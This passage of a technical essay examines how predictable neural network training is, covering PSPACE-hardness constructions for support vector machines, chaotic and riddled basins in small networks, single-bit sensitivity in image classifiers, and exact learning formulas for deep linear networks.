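As a made-up example, suppose a circuit has two inputs, a and b, and outputs NAND(a, b) and a. Starting from false-false, it produces true-false, true-true and false-true, then repeats these three outputs forever. If the target is false-true, the flag becomes positive on the third pass. If the target is false-false, the flag stays at 0 however long training continues.

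The gadgets for an extended circuit with n inputs and m gates use 13n + 19m + 4 examples per pass. With 101 inputs and 1,000 gates, there are 20,317 examples per pass and 1,104 weights, which is tiny by the standards of machine learning. The circuit ignores the input for the extra bit, and the other 100 inputs can take 2^100 different combinations of values. The run may therefore need about 10^30 passes before it repeats, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion passes a second.

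The theorem states that if training starts from all-zero weights and repeats the examples in the same order, the first weight becomes positive at some point if and only if the circuit produces its target at some point. Deciding whether the circuit ever does so is PSPACE-hard.

### What "hard" means here

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. There is no limit on time, and a program can run for exponentially long because it can reuse memory. The class P has a similar limit on time, and computer scientists usually treat it as the class of questions that can be solved efficiently. PSPACE contains P and also NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is deciding which player can force a win in a suitable generalisation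 of chess to larger boards.

A problem is PSPACE-hard if every question in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. The circuit problem is PSPACE-hard, and the gadgets translate it into a question about the first weight of a support vector machine. A method that always answered that question in polynomial time could therefore be used to answer every question in PSPACE in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE. Almost all researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the result rules out such a method only if they are right.

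The question is also in PSPACE when the weights stay bounded and need only a moderate number of digits, as they do in the construction. The weights can then take only finitely many values, so the run must eventually repeat itself. To answer the question, a computer needs to store only the current weights and a counter that shows when the run must have started repeating.

If P and PSPACE differ, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time method that works for every choice of data. It doesn't prove that training is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. A method that needed only 2^50 operations where the run takes 2^100 would be far faster than simulation, but its running time would still grow exponentially, so the theorem allows it. Many individual runs are also easy to predict. If the circuit counts upwards in binary, it takes 2^100 passes to return to its starting point, but anyone who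 recognises it as a counter knows that it will reach every possible target.

### Which questions and which data

Predicting the flag weight means predicting both the exact value of a single weight and whether an event ever happens. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that the same construction makes other predictions hard. With one change to the circuit, it is hard to predict whether a full pass ever leaves all the weights unchanged. With a larger number in the gadget that sets the flag, it is hard to predict whether the overall size of the weight vector ever exceeds some threshold. A summary of the state, such as this size, is therefore not always easy to predict. Here it is hard because the data tie the size to a single bit.

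The hard cases require someone to choose both the examples and their order. The theorem covers training that goes through the data in the same order on every pass, as many practitioners do. Shuffling the examples before each pass would put the gadgets' steps in the wrong order and break the circuit. Averaging the update over the whole data set would remove the order. Both points are inferences from the construction, and neither shows that the resulting runs are easy to predict.

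The basic proof uses a step size of 1, but the result holds for other fixed step sizes. For step size r, Chatziafratis and colleagues divide every input by √r, and the same computation runs with all weights multiplied by √r. With r = 0.0001, a weight of +0.01 represents true and −0.01 represents false. They also extend the proof to training with a moderate penalty on large weights, and to small neural networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU units provide the same kind of condition as the hinge loss. The gadgets for these networks can be very contrived. In a network with one hidden unit and a further weight after it, reversing a single bit takes 14 examples instead of two, and some weights temporarily reach 227,320.

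In the version with a penalty, the approximate course of training is much easier to predict. The loss over the whole data set has a single lowest point w\*, and standard guarantees for gradient descent imply that the weights come close to it, both in loss and in distance. The paper describes training as nearly converging when "viewed from afar". Efficient convex optimisation methods can find w\*, so one could forecast the approximate loss late in the run without following the passes. Knowing w\* doesn't help predict the sign of a weight whose value at w\* is close to zero, because small movements can still carry the weight back and forth across zero, and these movements are enough to carry out the computation.

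### Why least squares escapes the construction

The gadgets no longer work if the loss is changed slightly, to least squares. The loss on an example is then (y − w·x)², and its slope is a linear function of the weights. Each update on a given example therefore multiplies the weights by the same matrix and adds the same vector. Adding an entry fixed at 1 to the list of weights turns the whole update into a single matrix multiplication. Any sequence of these updates is also a matrix multiplication, so no sequence of examples can reproduce a NAND gate, which isn't linear.

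The one-weight calculation with the factor (1 − rh) also extends to many weights, which gives a shortcut. It multiplies the matrices for all the examples to get one matrix for a full pass, then raises this matrix to a power by repeated squaring. With 1,000 examples and a million passes, the run takes a billion updates. The shortcut takes 999 matrix multiplications to combine the examples' matrices and 25 more to get the millionth power. With 100 weights, a matrix multiplication takes about 5,000 times as much computation as an update, but the full run still takes nearly 200 times as much as the shortcut.

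Chatziafratis and colleagues add that the numbers in the matrices grow very long if the answers must be exact, so the method works best with limited precision. It also gives the weights at one chosen step, so it doesn't directly determine whether a weight is ever positive, which depends on every step.

### Runs that someone can afford

Nobody will ever complete the 2^100 passes in the example above. If a run is short enough to carry out, one can answer any question about it by simulating it. PSPACE-hardness has little to do with such runs. For them, irreducibility would mean that no method of prediction takes much less computation than the run itself, or that the steps have to happen one after another. The second meaning concerns time rather than computation, since doing the steps in parallel would give the answer sooner even if the total work stayed the same.

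A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a method that is easy to run in parallel. If a large number of processors could solve one P-complete problem in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists consider this unlikely, but again no one has proved it impossible.

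Chatziafratis and colleagues mention P-completeness only in an aside about step sizes that shrink during training. Each pass then works at a different scale, so their construction can't repeat the circuit, but a single pass can still evaluate it once. Finding the exact result of that pass would be P-complete. This should also hold for a fixed step size, because evaluating a given circuit is a standard P-complete problem and the second group of examples in the list above evaluates the circuit.

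Even this is far from showing that every step is necessary. P-completeness, together with the usual assumption, rules out a parallel method whose number of rounds grows as the square of the number of binary digits in the step count. For a million steps, which has 20 binary digits, that would be about 400 rounds. It doesn't rule out a method whose rounds grow as the square root of the number of steps, which would take 1,000 rounds here, or methods that reduce the total computation by a large constant factor. These conclusions follow from the definitions and don't establish whether such methods exist for training.

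The contrast with least squares is clearest in parallel computation. For least squares, one can multiply the 1,000 matrices of a pass in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a design for models that process sequences, explains why a non-linear update prevents this. In its example, a matrix S serves as the model's memory and changes with every item in the sequence. The size of the change depends on φ(Sk), where k comes from the current item and φ is a non-linear function. One can't combine two such updates in advance, because the second depends on the value of S that the first produces. The usual parallel method therefore fails, and N items take about N successive steps. This doesn't prove that no other parallel method exists.

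Simulation is efficient only if the numbers stay short. *Why ReLU?* (2026) examines networks whose units apply a polynomial, such as squaring, and requires exact arithmetic with fractions. In that setting, any algorithm, even a randomized one, is unlikely to be able to decide in polynomial time whether a single component of the gradient is positive or negative. Repeated squaring illustrates the difficulty, since a network that squares 3 in each of 50 successive layers would output a number with more than 500 trillion digits. Real computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, so one training step takes a predictable amount of time. The basic gadgets for support vector machines also need only a fixed number of digits, so their difficulty comes from the length of the run rather than the arithmetic.

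### Unlimited precision and undecidable questions

With unlimited precision, some learning processes become undecidable. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied the replicator dynamic, a model in which competing strategies make up shares of a population. If x_i is the share of strategy i and A is the table of payoffs, the share changes continuously at the rate

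dx_i/dt = x_i((Ax)_i − xᵀAx).

The expression in brackets is the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff, so strategies that do better than average spread. Earlier work had constructed a system of polynomial equations that can imitate any Turing machine, a computer with unlimited memory. Andrade and colleagues embedded that system in a game so that the shares enter a certain region if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide in every case whether the shares reach a given region. The game may need up to about 10^17 strategies, although the authors think this bound is loose.

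They also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching strategy. Their reason is that converging to an equilibrium is a special case of reaching a region. This reasoning is doubtful, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in the proof represent halted machines, not equilibria.

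A game with a fixed number of strategies must store the machine's whole memory in the digits of the shares, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Practical algorithms also move in steps instead of continuously. Andrade and colleagues proved only that the step-by-step version, called multiplicative weights, can imitate machines whose fate one can determine within some fixed number of steps. Their bound on the gap between the stepwise and continuous versions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a longer computation needs smaller steps. Whether multiplicative weights can imitate every Turing machine remained open.

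Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, found a similar dependence on precision when they asked whether an algorithm can recover a network exactly from examples of its inputs and outputs. If the weights may be any real numbers, no single algorithm can do so for all networks, and no algorithm can reliably tell when an approximate solution to a non-computable problem will fail. These limits disappear when the values come from a finite set, as they do on real hardware. The theorems concern whether training can succeed, not where a particular run will go, but they also suggest that undecidability is the wrong concern for a network trained on a computer.

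In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) set out to show something more hopeful, that one can always redesign a network so that gradient descent finds good weights. Given an algorithm that finds such weights and always halts, Welper builds a larger network around the original one. Training the larger network imitates the algorithm step by step, takes one more step than the algorithm, and leaves the same weights in the original network. Here the complexity lies in the network's design, whereas in the support vector machine it lies in the data. The construction also uses a variant of gradient descent that jumps between the corners of a geometric figure, and operations that block the gradient in parts of the network. Welper does not intend the construction for practical use. The result implies that predicting the final weights of such networks is as hard as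 predicting the output of the algorithms they imitate.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A hardness theorem about a family of problems requires only that some members be hard, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary use, as the history of the k-means method shows. The method sorts data points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Roughgarden and Wang (2016) proved in *The Complexity of the k-means Method* that finding the final centres is PSPACE-hard. In their proof, as in the later work on gradient descent, the data form a circuit. The position of a centre represents true or false, and a centre changes position when another centre takes over some of its points. The circuit runs 2^n times when there are n layers of gadgets that return the centres to their starting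 positions.

Yet k-means is one of the most popular methods for grouping data, largely because it usually finishes very quickly. Roughgarden and Wang cite a result that helps explain why exponential runs are rare in practice. Adding a little random noise to any data set makes the expected running time polynomial in the size of the data and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The exponential runs require points in exactly the right places, and noise moves them. This result doesn't provide a way to predict the outcome without running k-means, but it means the run is usually short enough that no shortcut is needed.

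Noise would probably also disrupt the support vector machine's gadgets. Suppose that the first example for resetting one gate's weight contains −2.01 instead of −2, an error of half a per cent. Each time the gate has been true, the reset leaves its weight 0.01 lower than before. No later example corrects the error, because every update adds a fixed amount. After about 75 such passes, copying a false value from this weight leaves the original positive, and the circuit starts to make mistakes. A computation that needs 2^100 passes would therefore fail. This calculation is an inference from the published gadgets, and one could perhaps design sturdier ones. The disrupted run might also be complicated in some other way.

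A second kind of worst case concerns what gradient descent can learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) considers parity functions, which output whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Neural networks can represent every parity function, but gradient descent can't learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of bits. So any theory in which gradient descent succeeds on every target a network can represent must be wrong. Since training works well in practice, practical targets must have some helpful property that the worst cases lack.

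Gradient descent does not seem to fail on the hard targets because it gets stuck in poor local minima. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent parity. They proved that, for any target the model can represent, every local minimum (a point where every small change raises the loss) is a global one if the weights are the smallest that produce the same output. Even without that condition, there is always a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Both results apply to hard and easy targets alike.

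The difficulty may come instead from very flat saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction eventually leads down. For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle point where moving a small distance s away lowers the loss by at most a constant times s^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits and s = 0.1, this is a constant times 10^−33. A run that got close enough to such a point could stay there for an extremely long time. They proved that the saddle point exists, but only suggested that such points are why some targets are hard to learn.

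A target that is hard to learn can be easy to forecast. If a network stays near a flat saddle point for longer than any feasible training run, its loss at step 1,000,000 will be almost the same as at step 1,000. A support vector machine, by contrast, is easy to train but can be hard to forecast. Its hinge loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima or saddle points, and gradient descent with a small penalty on large weights comes close to the best solution. Yet the exact path of its weights can carry out any computation that fits in its memory.

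## A two-neuron network whose outcome turns on tiny differences

Training can be hard to forecast even when nobody has hidden a computation in the data. In some runs, changing the last stored digit of one starting weight leads to a different final network. Ly and Gong (2025) studied this sensitivity in a network with two neurons and four weights in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*. They concluded that there is no shortcut to predicting the outcome of training, but sensitivity to starting weights is a different property from computational irreducibility.

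### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

Suppose a process starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If two starting numbers differ by 10^−16, their difference doubles at every step and exceeds 0.1 at step 50. A process that amplifies small differences like this while staying within bounds is chaotic.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures the average rate of amplification. After t steps, a small starting difference δ has grown to about e^(λt)δ. For the doubling process, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a state made up of many numbers, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, use the definition

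λ = lim (T→∞) (1/T) log ‖J_T J_(T−1) ⋯ J_1‖.

The matrix J_t describes how a slight change in the state before step t affects the state after it, and the double bars denote how much a matrix can stretch a vector. A negative λ means that small differences die out, and Gonzalez and colleagues call such a system predictable. In the one-weight example, where every step multiplies the error by 0.99, λ is ln 0.99, or about −0.01.

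If λ is positive, an error of size δ grows to a tolerance Δ after about (1/λ) log(Δ/δ) steps. Because of the logarithm, each extra correct digit in the starting point adds the same small number of steps to the forecast, about 3.3 in the doubling process. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) uses the weather as an example. Weather forecasts are typically accurate for a few days, and because the weather is chaotic, much better measurements extend them only slightly.

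### Basins full of holes

Some long-term prediction is possible even when a system is chaotic. A chaotic run often stays near one attractor, a set of states that nearby runs approach and then don't leave. We can then predict the attractor even if we can't predict where in it the run will be. Prediction is harder when there are several attractors. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which runs end at that attractor. Two basins often meet at a boundary, like the watershed between two rivers, and then a small error in the starting point can change which attractor we predict only if the run starts near that boundary.

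In a riddled basin, a small error can matter anywhere. We can see this by adding a second number y to the doubling process to represent the distance from an attractor. Each doubling removes the first binary digit of x, and y doubles if that digit is 1 and shrinks to a quarter of its value if it is 0. If y reaches 1, the run escapes permanently. Zeros shrink y more than ones enlarge it, so y tends toward 0, but a long enough series of ones makes it escape. From y = 1/4, about 62% of the possible values of x lead to the attractor and 38% to an escape. However many digits of x we specify, the later digits could still contain enough ones for an escape. Every start that leads to the attractor therefore has starts arbitrarily close to it that escape.

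### Four weights and a large step

Ly and Gong's network turns one number x into another:

f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)]

Each neuron has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. The function tanh is S-shaped, with values between −1 and 1. The training data are eight randomly generated pairs of inputs and targets, and the loss is the average squared error. Gradient descent uses all eight pairs at every step, so nothing is random after the start. The step size is 2.5.

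If the two neurons start as copies, with u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂, gradient descent changes both in the same way and they remain copies. Neurons that start as mirror images, with u₁ = −u₂ and v₁ = −v₂, also remain mirror images. The copies form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, and so do the mirror images. Most runs from random starts approach one of these planes, and in some runs the weights grow without limit.

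In the plane of copies, the weights do not settle down but keep moving chaotically. Ly and Gong calculated four Lyapunov exponents for this motion:

| Direction | Exponents | Average effect of the larger exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Within the plane | 0.1564 and 0.0256 | Differences grow by about 17% per step |
| Away from the plane | −0.0645 and −0.2047 | Distance from the plane shrinks by about 6% per step |

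At the first of these rates, an error of 10^−16 reaches 0.1 after about 221 steps. The negative exponents mean that the plane attracts nearby runs on average, but not always. The exponent that averages −0.0645 was positive in 25.3% of stretches of 32 steps, 9.4% of stretches of 128 steps, and 0.8% of stretches of 512 steps. During a stretch when it is positive, two neurons that are nearly copies become less alike, and the run may move to the plane of mirror images or grow without limit. These stretches have the same effect as a long series of ones in the doubling example.

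A theorem gives sufficient conditions for a riddled basin. The attractor must be chaotic and lie in a plane or similar subspace that runs cannot leave once they are exactly in it. It must also contain repeating paths that push nearby runs away, and another attractor must exist elsewhere. Ly and Gong inferred the repeating paths from the positive stretches rather than finding them directly, so the case for riddling in this network is partly numerical.

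### Why halving the uncertainty takes 24 digits

To measure the sensitivity, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks for each of several sizes of starting difference ε. They shifted each weight of one network in a pair by a random amount of up to ε, trained both for 1,000 steps and counted how often the outcomes differed. For small ε, the share of differing pairs followed

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ, with φ = 0.0126 ± 0.0002.

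The number φ is the uncertainty exponent. If two basins meet at a smooth boundary, φ is 1, so one more decimal digit of precision cuts the uncertain share to a tenth. Here, one more digit multiplies it by 10^−0.0126, or about 0.971, a reduction of only 2.9%. The number of extra digits n needed to halve the uncertain share satisfies 10^(−0.0126n) = 1/2, which gives

n = log₁₀ 2 / 0.0126 = 0.30103 / 0.0126 ≈ 23.9.

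Standard double-precision numbers have only about 16 decimal digits in total.

This uncertainty is less important than it seems, because copies and mirror images can compute the same function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both a neuron's weights leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. Every run that ends in copies therefore has a partner that starts with the second neuron's signs reversed, ends in mirror images, and produces identical outputs at every step. Whether a run ends in copies or mirror images doesn't determine how well the network fits its data, though whether the weights grow without limit does affect the outputs.

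### What an exactly known start settles

Beyond sensitivity to the starting point, Ly and Gong claim that even someone who knew that point perfectly could not predict the outcome with certainty, that the outcome is undecidable, and that one has to follow the run to its end. The first claim is wrong for any fixed number of steps, because the process is deterministic and an exact simulation from a known start gives the answer. The paper's maps of outcomes consist of millions of such answers, each found by training the network for 1,000 steps.

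The undecidability claim concerns unlimited time and starting points with infinitely many digits. In a riddled basin, an algorithm that reads the digits one by one can never safely stop, because the remaining digits may lead to a different outcome. But a starting point that a computer can store has finitely many digits, so an algorithm can read them all. Ly and Gong call the outcome undecidable if no algorithm predicts it correctly for all starting points outside a set of zero volume. The starting points that a computer can store form a set of zero volume, so an algorithm that predicted the outcome correctly for all of them would not contradict the claim.

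The doubling example also shows that a riddled basin doesn't rule out a shortcut. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, so a run from x = 1/3 alternately quarters and doubles y, halving it every two steps. From y = 1/4, the run goes to 1/16, then 1/8, and never escapes. Because the pattern repeats, the first two steps determine the rest of the run. After a million steps, y is ¼ × (½)^500,000.

Two of Ly and Gong's results cast further doubt on the stronger claims. For any positive φ, f(ε) falls to zero as ε does, however slowly, so no uncertainty remains once the start is known exactly. When they trained a network that started exactly in the plane of copies, its weights moved chaotically for about 94,000 steps and then suddenly grew without limit. They regard this as an illustration of uncomputable behaviour, but it could also mean that the chaotic motion is temporary, though very long. If the weights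 eventually grow without limit in every such run, the final outcome is always the same and only its timing is hard to predict.

### From four weights to 12,036

Ly and Gong found no riddling in the tiny network at a step size of 0.1, and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1. The step size of 2.5 can't be compared directly with those of other networks, because the effect of a step also depends on the curvature of the loss. In the one-weight example, whether the run blows up depends only on the product of step size and curvature.

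Ly and Gong therefore tested a 12-layer image classifier with 12,036 weights at a step size of 0.1, which gave the best average performance in their comparison. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits after mislabelling half the images. They fixed the order of the data, varied only the starting weights, and classified the trained networks by which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to almost nothing. One map of starting points contained 1,772 different outcomes. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so knowing the starting weights more precisely did not measurably improve predictions of the outcome. When they changed one starting weight of a reference network by a single bit, 60.7% of the runs lost the same neurons as the reference run.

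This is good evidence of extreme sensitivity in a larger network, but weaker evidence of riddling in the strict sense, because a computer that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits can't check that a basin has holes at every scale. Ly and Gong couldn't check the mathematical conditions directly in a network this large, so they argue from other researchers' results that deep networks meet them. They also chose mislabelled data partly to make neurons vanish sooner, so the experiment favours vanishing neurons.

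They later revised the paper, added tests with correct labels, and described the sensitive range of step sizes as "riddling-like". In those tests, two digit classifiers that started nearly identical disagreed on an average of 3.5% of test images at a step size of 0.1, and about 0.4% at 0.001. For BERT, a language model they trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the disagreement was 27% at a nearly optimal step size and 0.1% at one 500 times smaller. Large steps therefore make outcomes sensitive in ordinary networks too. It is less clear whether networks must trade predictability for good performance, as Ly and Gong conjectured, because the digit classifiers trained on correct labels showed no such trade-off.

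### One bit in an ordinary network

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, had already found that changing a single bit can affect the training of a conventional image classifier. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then repeated the run after changing one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

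Across 100 runs with different one-bit changes, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of test images. When Summers and Dinneen varied the initial weights, the order of the data and all other random choices at once, the figures were 0.26 points and 10.7%.

The effect of a one-bit change depends on the network's depth. In a classifier without hidden layers, such changes had no effect on any test prediction, and each altered run stayed extremely close to the original throughout training. With one hidden layer, the standard deviation rose to 0.28 points for a fully connected layer and 0.14 for a convolutional one, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

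### When two runs stop separating

Researchers can also wait before they disturb a run. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network for part of its run and copied it.
2. They slightly changed the weights of one copy.
3. They trained both copies to the end with the same data in the same order.
4. They measured the loss of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results.

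If the loss rises along the line, there is a barrier between the two networks, which suggests they lie in separate valleys of the loss. In a 20-layer image classifier, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. Disturbances of the same size had far less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, it took changes of about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights to produce a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size at the beginning reduced the sensitivity but didn't eliminate it.

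Kwok and colleagues took the term "butterfly effect" from chaos theory, but the distance between the weights of two runs did not grow exponentially during training. A single Lyapunov exponent therefore doesn't describe these runs well, and the formula for the forecasting horizon may not apply to them.

The data order has a similar effect. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) split runs at different points and trained the two copies with different data orders and random alterations to the images. When they split a run at the start, networks halfway along the line between the two trained copies often performed no better than guessing. When they split a 20-layer network's run after 3% of training, there was no barrier between the copies, which they defined as an increase in error of less than two percentage points. They call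 this linear mode connectivity. A 50-layer network trained on a much larger collection of photographs reached this point after 20% of training. A very small digit classifier had no barrier even when its run was split at the start.

These results show that the valley in which a run ends is fixed early, but after 3% of training someone still has to complete one run to learn which valley it is. The result can then be used to predict where further copies of the same early network will end.

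Early training may determine which valley a network ends up in without determining every prediction it makes. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then introduced randomness. Final accuracy varied almost as much as it did with randomness from the start. This seems to contradict the pattern described above, but they measured differences in accuracy, not barriers, and networks without a barrier between them can still disagree about individual images.

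### The edge between training and blowing up

The outcome can be as sensitive to the training settings as to the starting weights. In the one-weight example, a single step size separates convergence from divergence. In *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped this boundary for a network with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units and a separate step size for each of its two layers of weights. He trained the network from the same starting weights for every pair of step sizes and coloured the pair's point on the map by whether the run converged or diverged.

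The boundary turned out to be fractal, with new detail at each magnification until the computer's 16 digits of precision ran out. He found fractals in every variation he tried, including one without the non-linear function. The map can still be used to predict that training will converge in large areas away from the boundary. But the best settings tend to lie near the boundary, because training is fastest when the steps are almost too large, so people looking for efficient settings have to search where small changes matter most.

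### Different networks, nearly the same accuracy

One could object that these differences matter little if the resulting networks are equally good. Excluding those whose weights had all shrunk towards zero, the 12-layer networks on Ly and Gong's map had an average test accuracy of 97.6%, with a spread of 0.5 points. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy is also easy to forecast from a single run. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, another run will fall within 0.6 points of the first about 95% of the time.

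*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) helps explain why networks that disagree on many images can differ so little in accuracy. It finds that the errors of repeatedly trained networks behave roughly as if they were independent. If so, most of the disagreements between two networks cancel out when their correct answers are counted. Two of Summers and Dinneen's networks disagree on about 1,060 of 10,000 test images. Suppose exactly one network is right about each of these images, and a coin toss decides which. The difference in their numbers of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √1,060, or about 33 images. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points in a single network's accuracy, close to the measured 0.21.

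The differences matter when someone relies on individual predictions. A person whose scan or loan application falls among the 10.6% of disputed cases may get a different result after retraining, even though the system's accuracy is unchanged. They also matter in research, where an improvement of 0.3 points between two single runs could easily be chance. Developers who want to merge two networks by averaging their weights need runs with no barrier between them. Disagreement is useful in an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. When Summers and Dinneen combined pairs of networks that differed at first by one bit, the pairs gained an average of 1.82 points.

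### Why sensitivity is not irreducibility

As Wolfram's contrast with chaos implies, a process can be sensitive to its starting point without being irreducible. The doubling process, for example, has a simple shortcut. Starting from exactly 1/7, x goes to 2/7, 4/7 and back to 1/7, repeating every three steps. Dividing 1,000,000 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so x is 2/7 after a million steps.

Chatziafratis and colleagues' support vector machine, by contrast, doesn't amplify small errors in its starting weights but is still hard to predict. If the error is small enough, the same examples trigger the same fixed updates, so the error stays the same size forever and λ is 0. Predicting the machine's flag weight is nevertheless PSPACE-hard, and more precise starting weights would not help because the difficulty lies entirely in the computation.

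Sensitivity still matters for shortcuts because many practical ones, such as linearised models, are approximations. If the network is sensitive, their small early errors in the weights grow.

The Lyapunov exponent also affects whether the steps of a process can be computed in parallel. Gonzalez and colleagues examined methods that start with a guess for all T states. If f_t is the rule for step t, the mismatch at that step is s_t − f_t(s_(t−1)), and only the true path has no mismatches. The methods replace each step with a linear approximation around the current guess and combine these approximations in about log T parallel rounds. They use the result as the next guess and repeat until the mismatches disappear.

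Gonzalez and colleagues proved that if λ is negative, the time for the whole calculation grows at most as (log T)², given enough processors. If λ is positive, a guessed path can follow the rule almost perfectly and still be far from the true path. Suppose a guess has an error of 10^−16 in the first state and follows the rule exactly from then on. Its total mismatch is only 10^−16, but its later states may be completely wrong. When λ is positive, finding the true path generally takes too many repetitions to be worthwhile.

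A negative exponent therefore makes the answer available sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. The method may require much more work than the run, because the full matrix for one step of a network with a million weights has 10^12 entries. Unlike a proof of P-completeness, a positive exponent hinders only methods that search for the path by reducing mismatches. For example, the doubling process has a positive exponent, but a formula gives its state at any step when the starting fraction is known.

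## Networks whose whole course of learning can be calculated

The formula for the one-weight example relies on constant curvature, but some networks whose curvature changes during training have formulas too. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for the state of certain multilayer networks at any time during training.

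### A formula for two layers

The network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of its two layers. It is linear because no non-linear function is applied between the layers. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would learn differently, because in the two-layer network each layer's updates depend on the other layer's weights.

Saxe and colleagues use squared error and steps so small that training is effectively continuous. Time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size. They also assume whitened inputs, whose separate numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. If C is the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs in the training data, the weights change at the rates

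dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits C into components that each link one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong component might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one might distinguish birds from fish.

Suppose that the starting weights send each component through its own direction in the hidden layer. The components then never interact, and two numbers describe each of them: p, the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and q, the weight from there to the output pattern. They change at the rates

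dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

The squares p² and q² both grow at the rate 2pq(s − pq), so their difference stays constant, and if p and q start equal they remain equal. The product a = pq measures how much of the component the network has learned. Its rate of change is

da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

The ratio a/(s − a) compares what the network has learned with what remains. It grows at the constant relative rate 2s, so after time t it is e^(2st) times its starting value. Solving for a gives

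a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting value of a. The component reaches half its strength when the ratio is 1, at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s).

With a₀ = 0.001, this time is about 1.33 for a component of strength 3 and about 3.45 for one of strength 1, or about 1,330 and 3,450 steps at a step size of 0.001.

| Time | Learned, s = 3 | Learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
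| 1 | 0.356 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.957 |

Decomposing C takes roughly as much work as a few dozen training steps if the layers are of similar size. The formula then gives the state at step 1,000,000 as easily as at step 10.

### Plateaus, sudden rises and the zero start

While a is tiny, it multiplies by about e^(2s) per unit of time, or 7.4 for s = 1. An increase from 0.001 to 0.0074 hardly affects the loss, so the loss curve looks flat even though a is growing exponentially. The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength then takes ln 81/(2s), or about 2.2 units of time for s = 1, however small the starting value. The wait before this rise is about 2.4 units if a starts at a thousandth, and 5.8 if it starts at a millionth. In a network with several components, the loss falls in stages as the network learns each component, starting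 with the strongest.

If p and q are both exactly zero, the component never moves, because each layer's update contains the other layer's weight as a factor and both rates are therefore zero. Zero is an unstable resting point, so any positive a₀ eventually leads away from it. A run with exactly opposite weights, p = −q, moves towards zero and stalls there.

During the plateau, a small difference between two runs grows exponentially, much as in a chaotic process. But both runs approach the same value s, so the difference later disappears. A tenfold error in a₀ shifts the predicted half-learning time by only about 1.15/s. Ly and Gong's two-neuron network, by contrast, can end in a different state if the last digit of a weight changes.

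### What the formula requires

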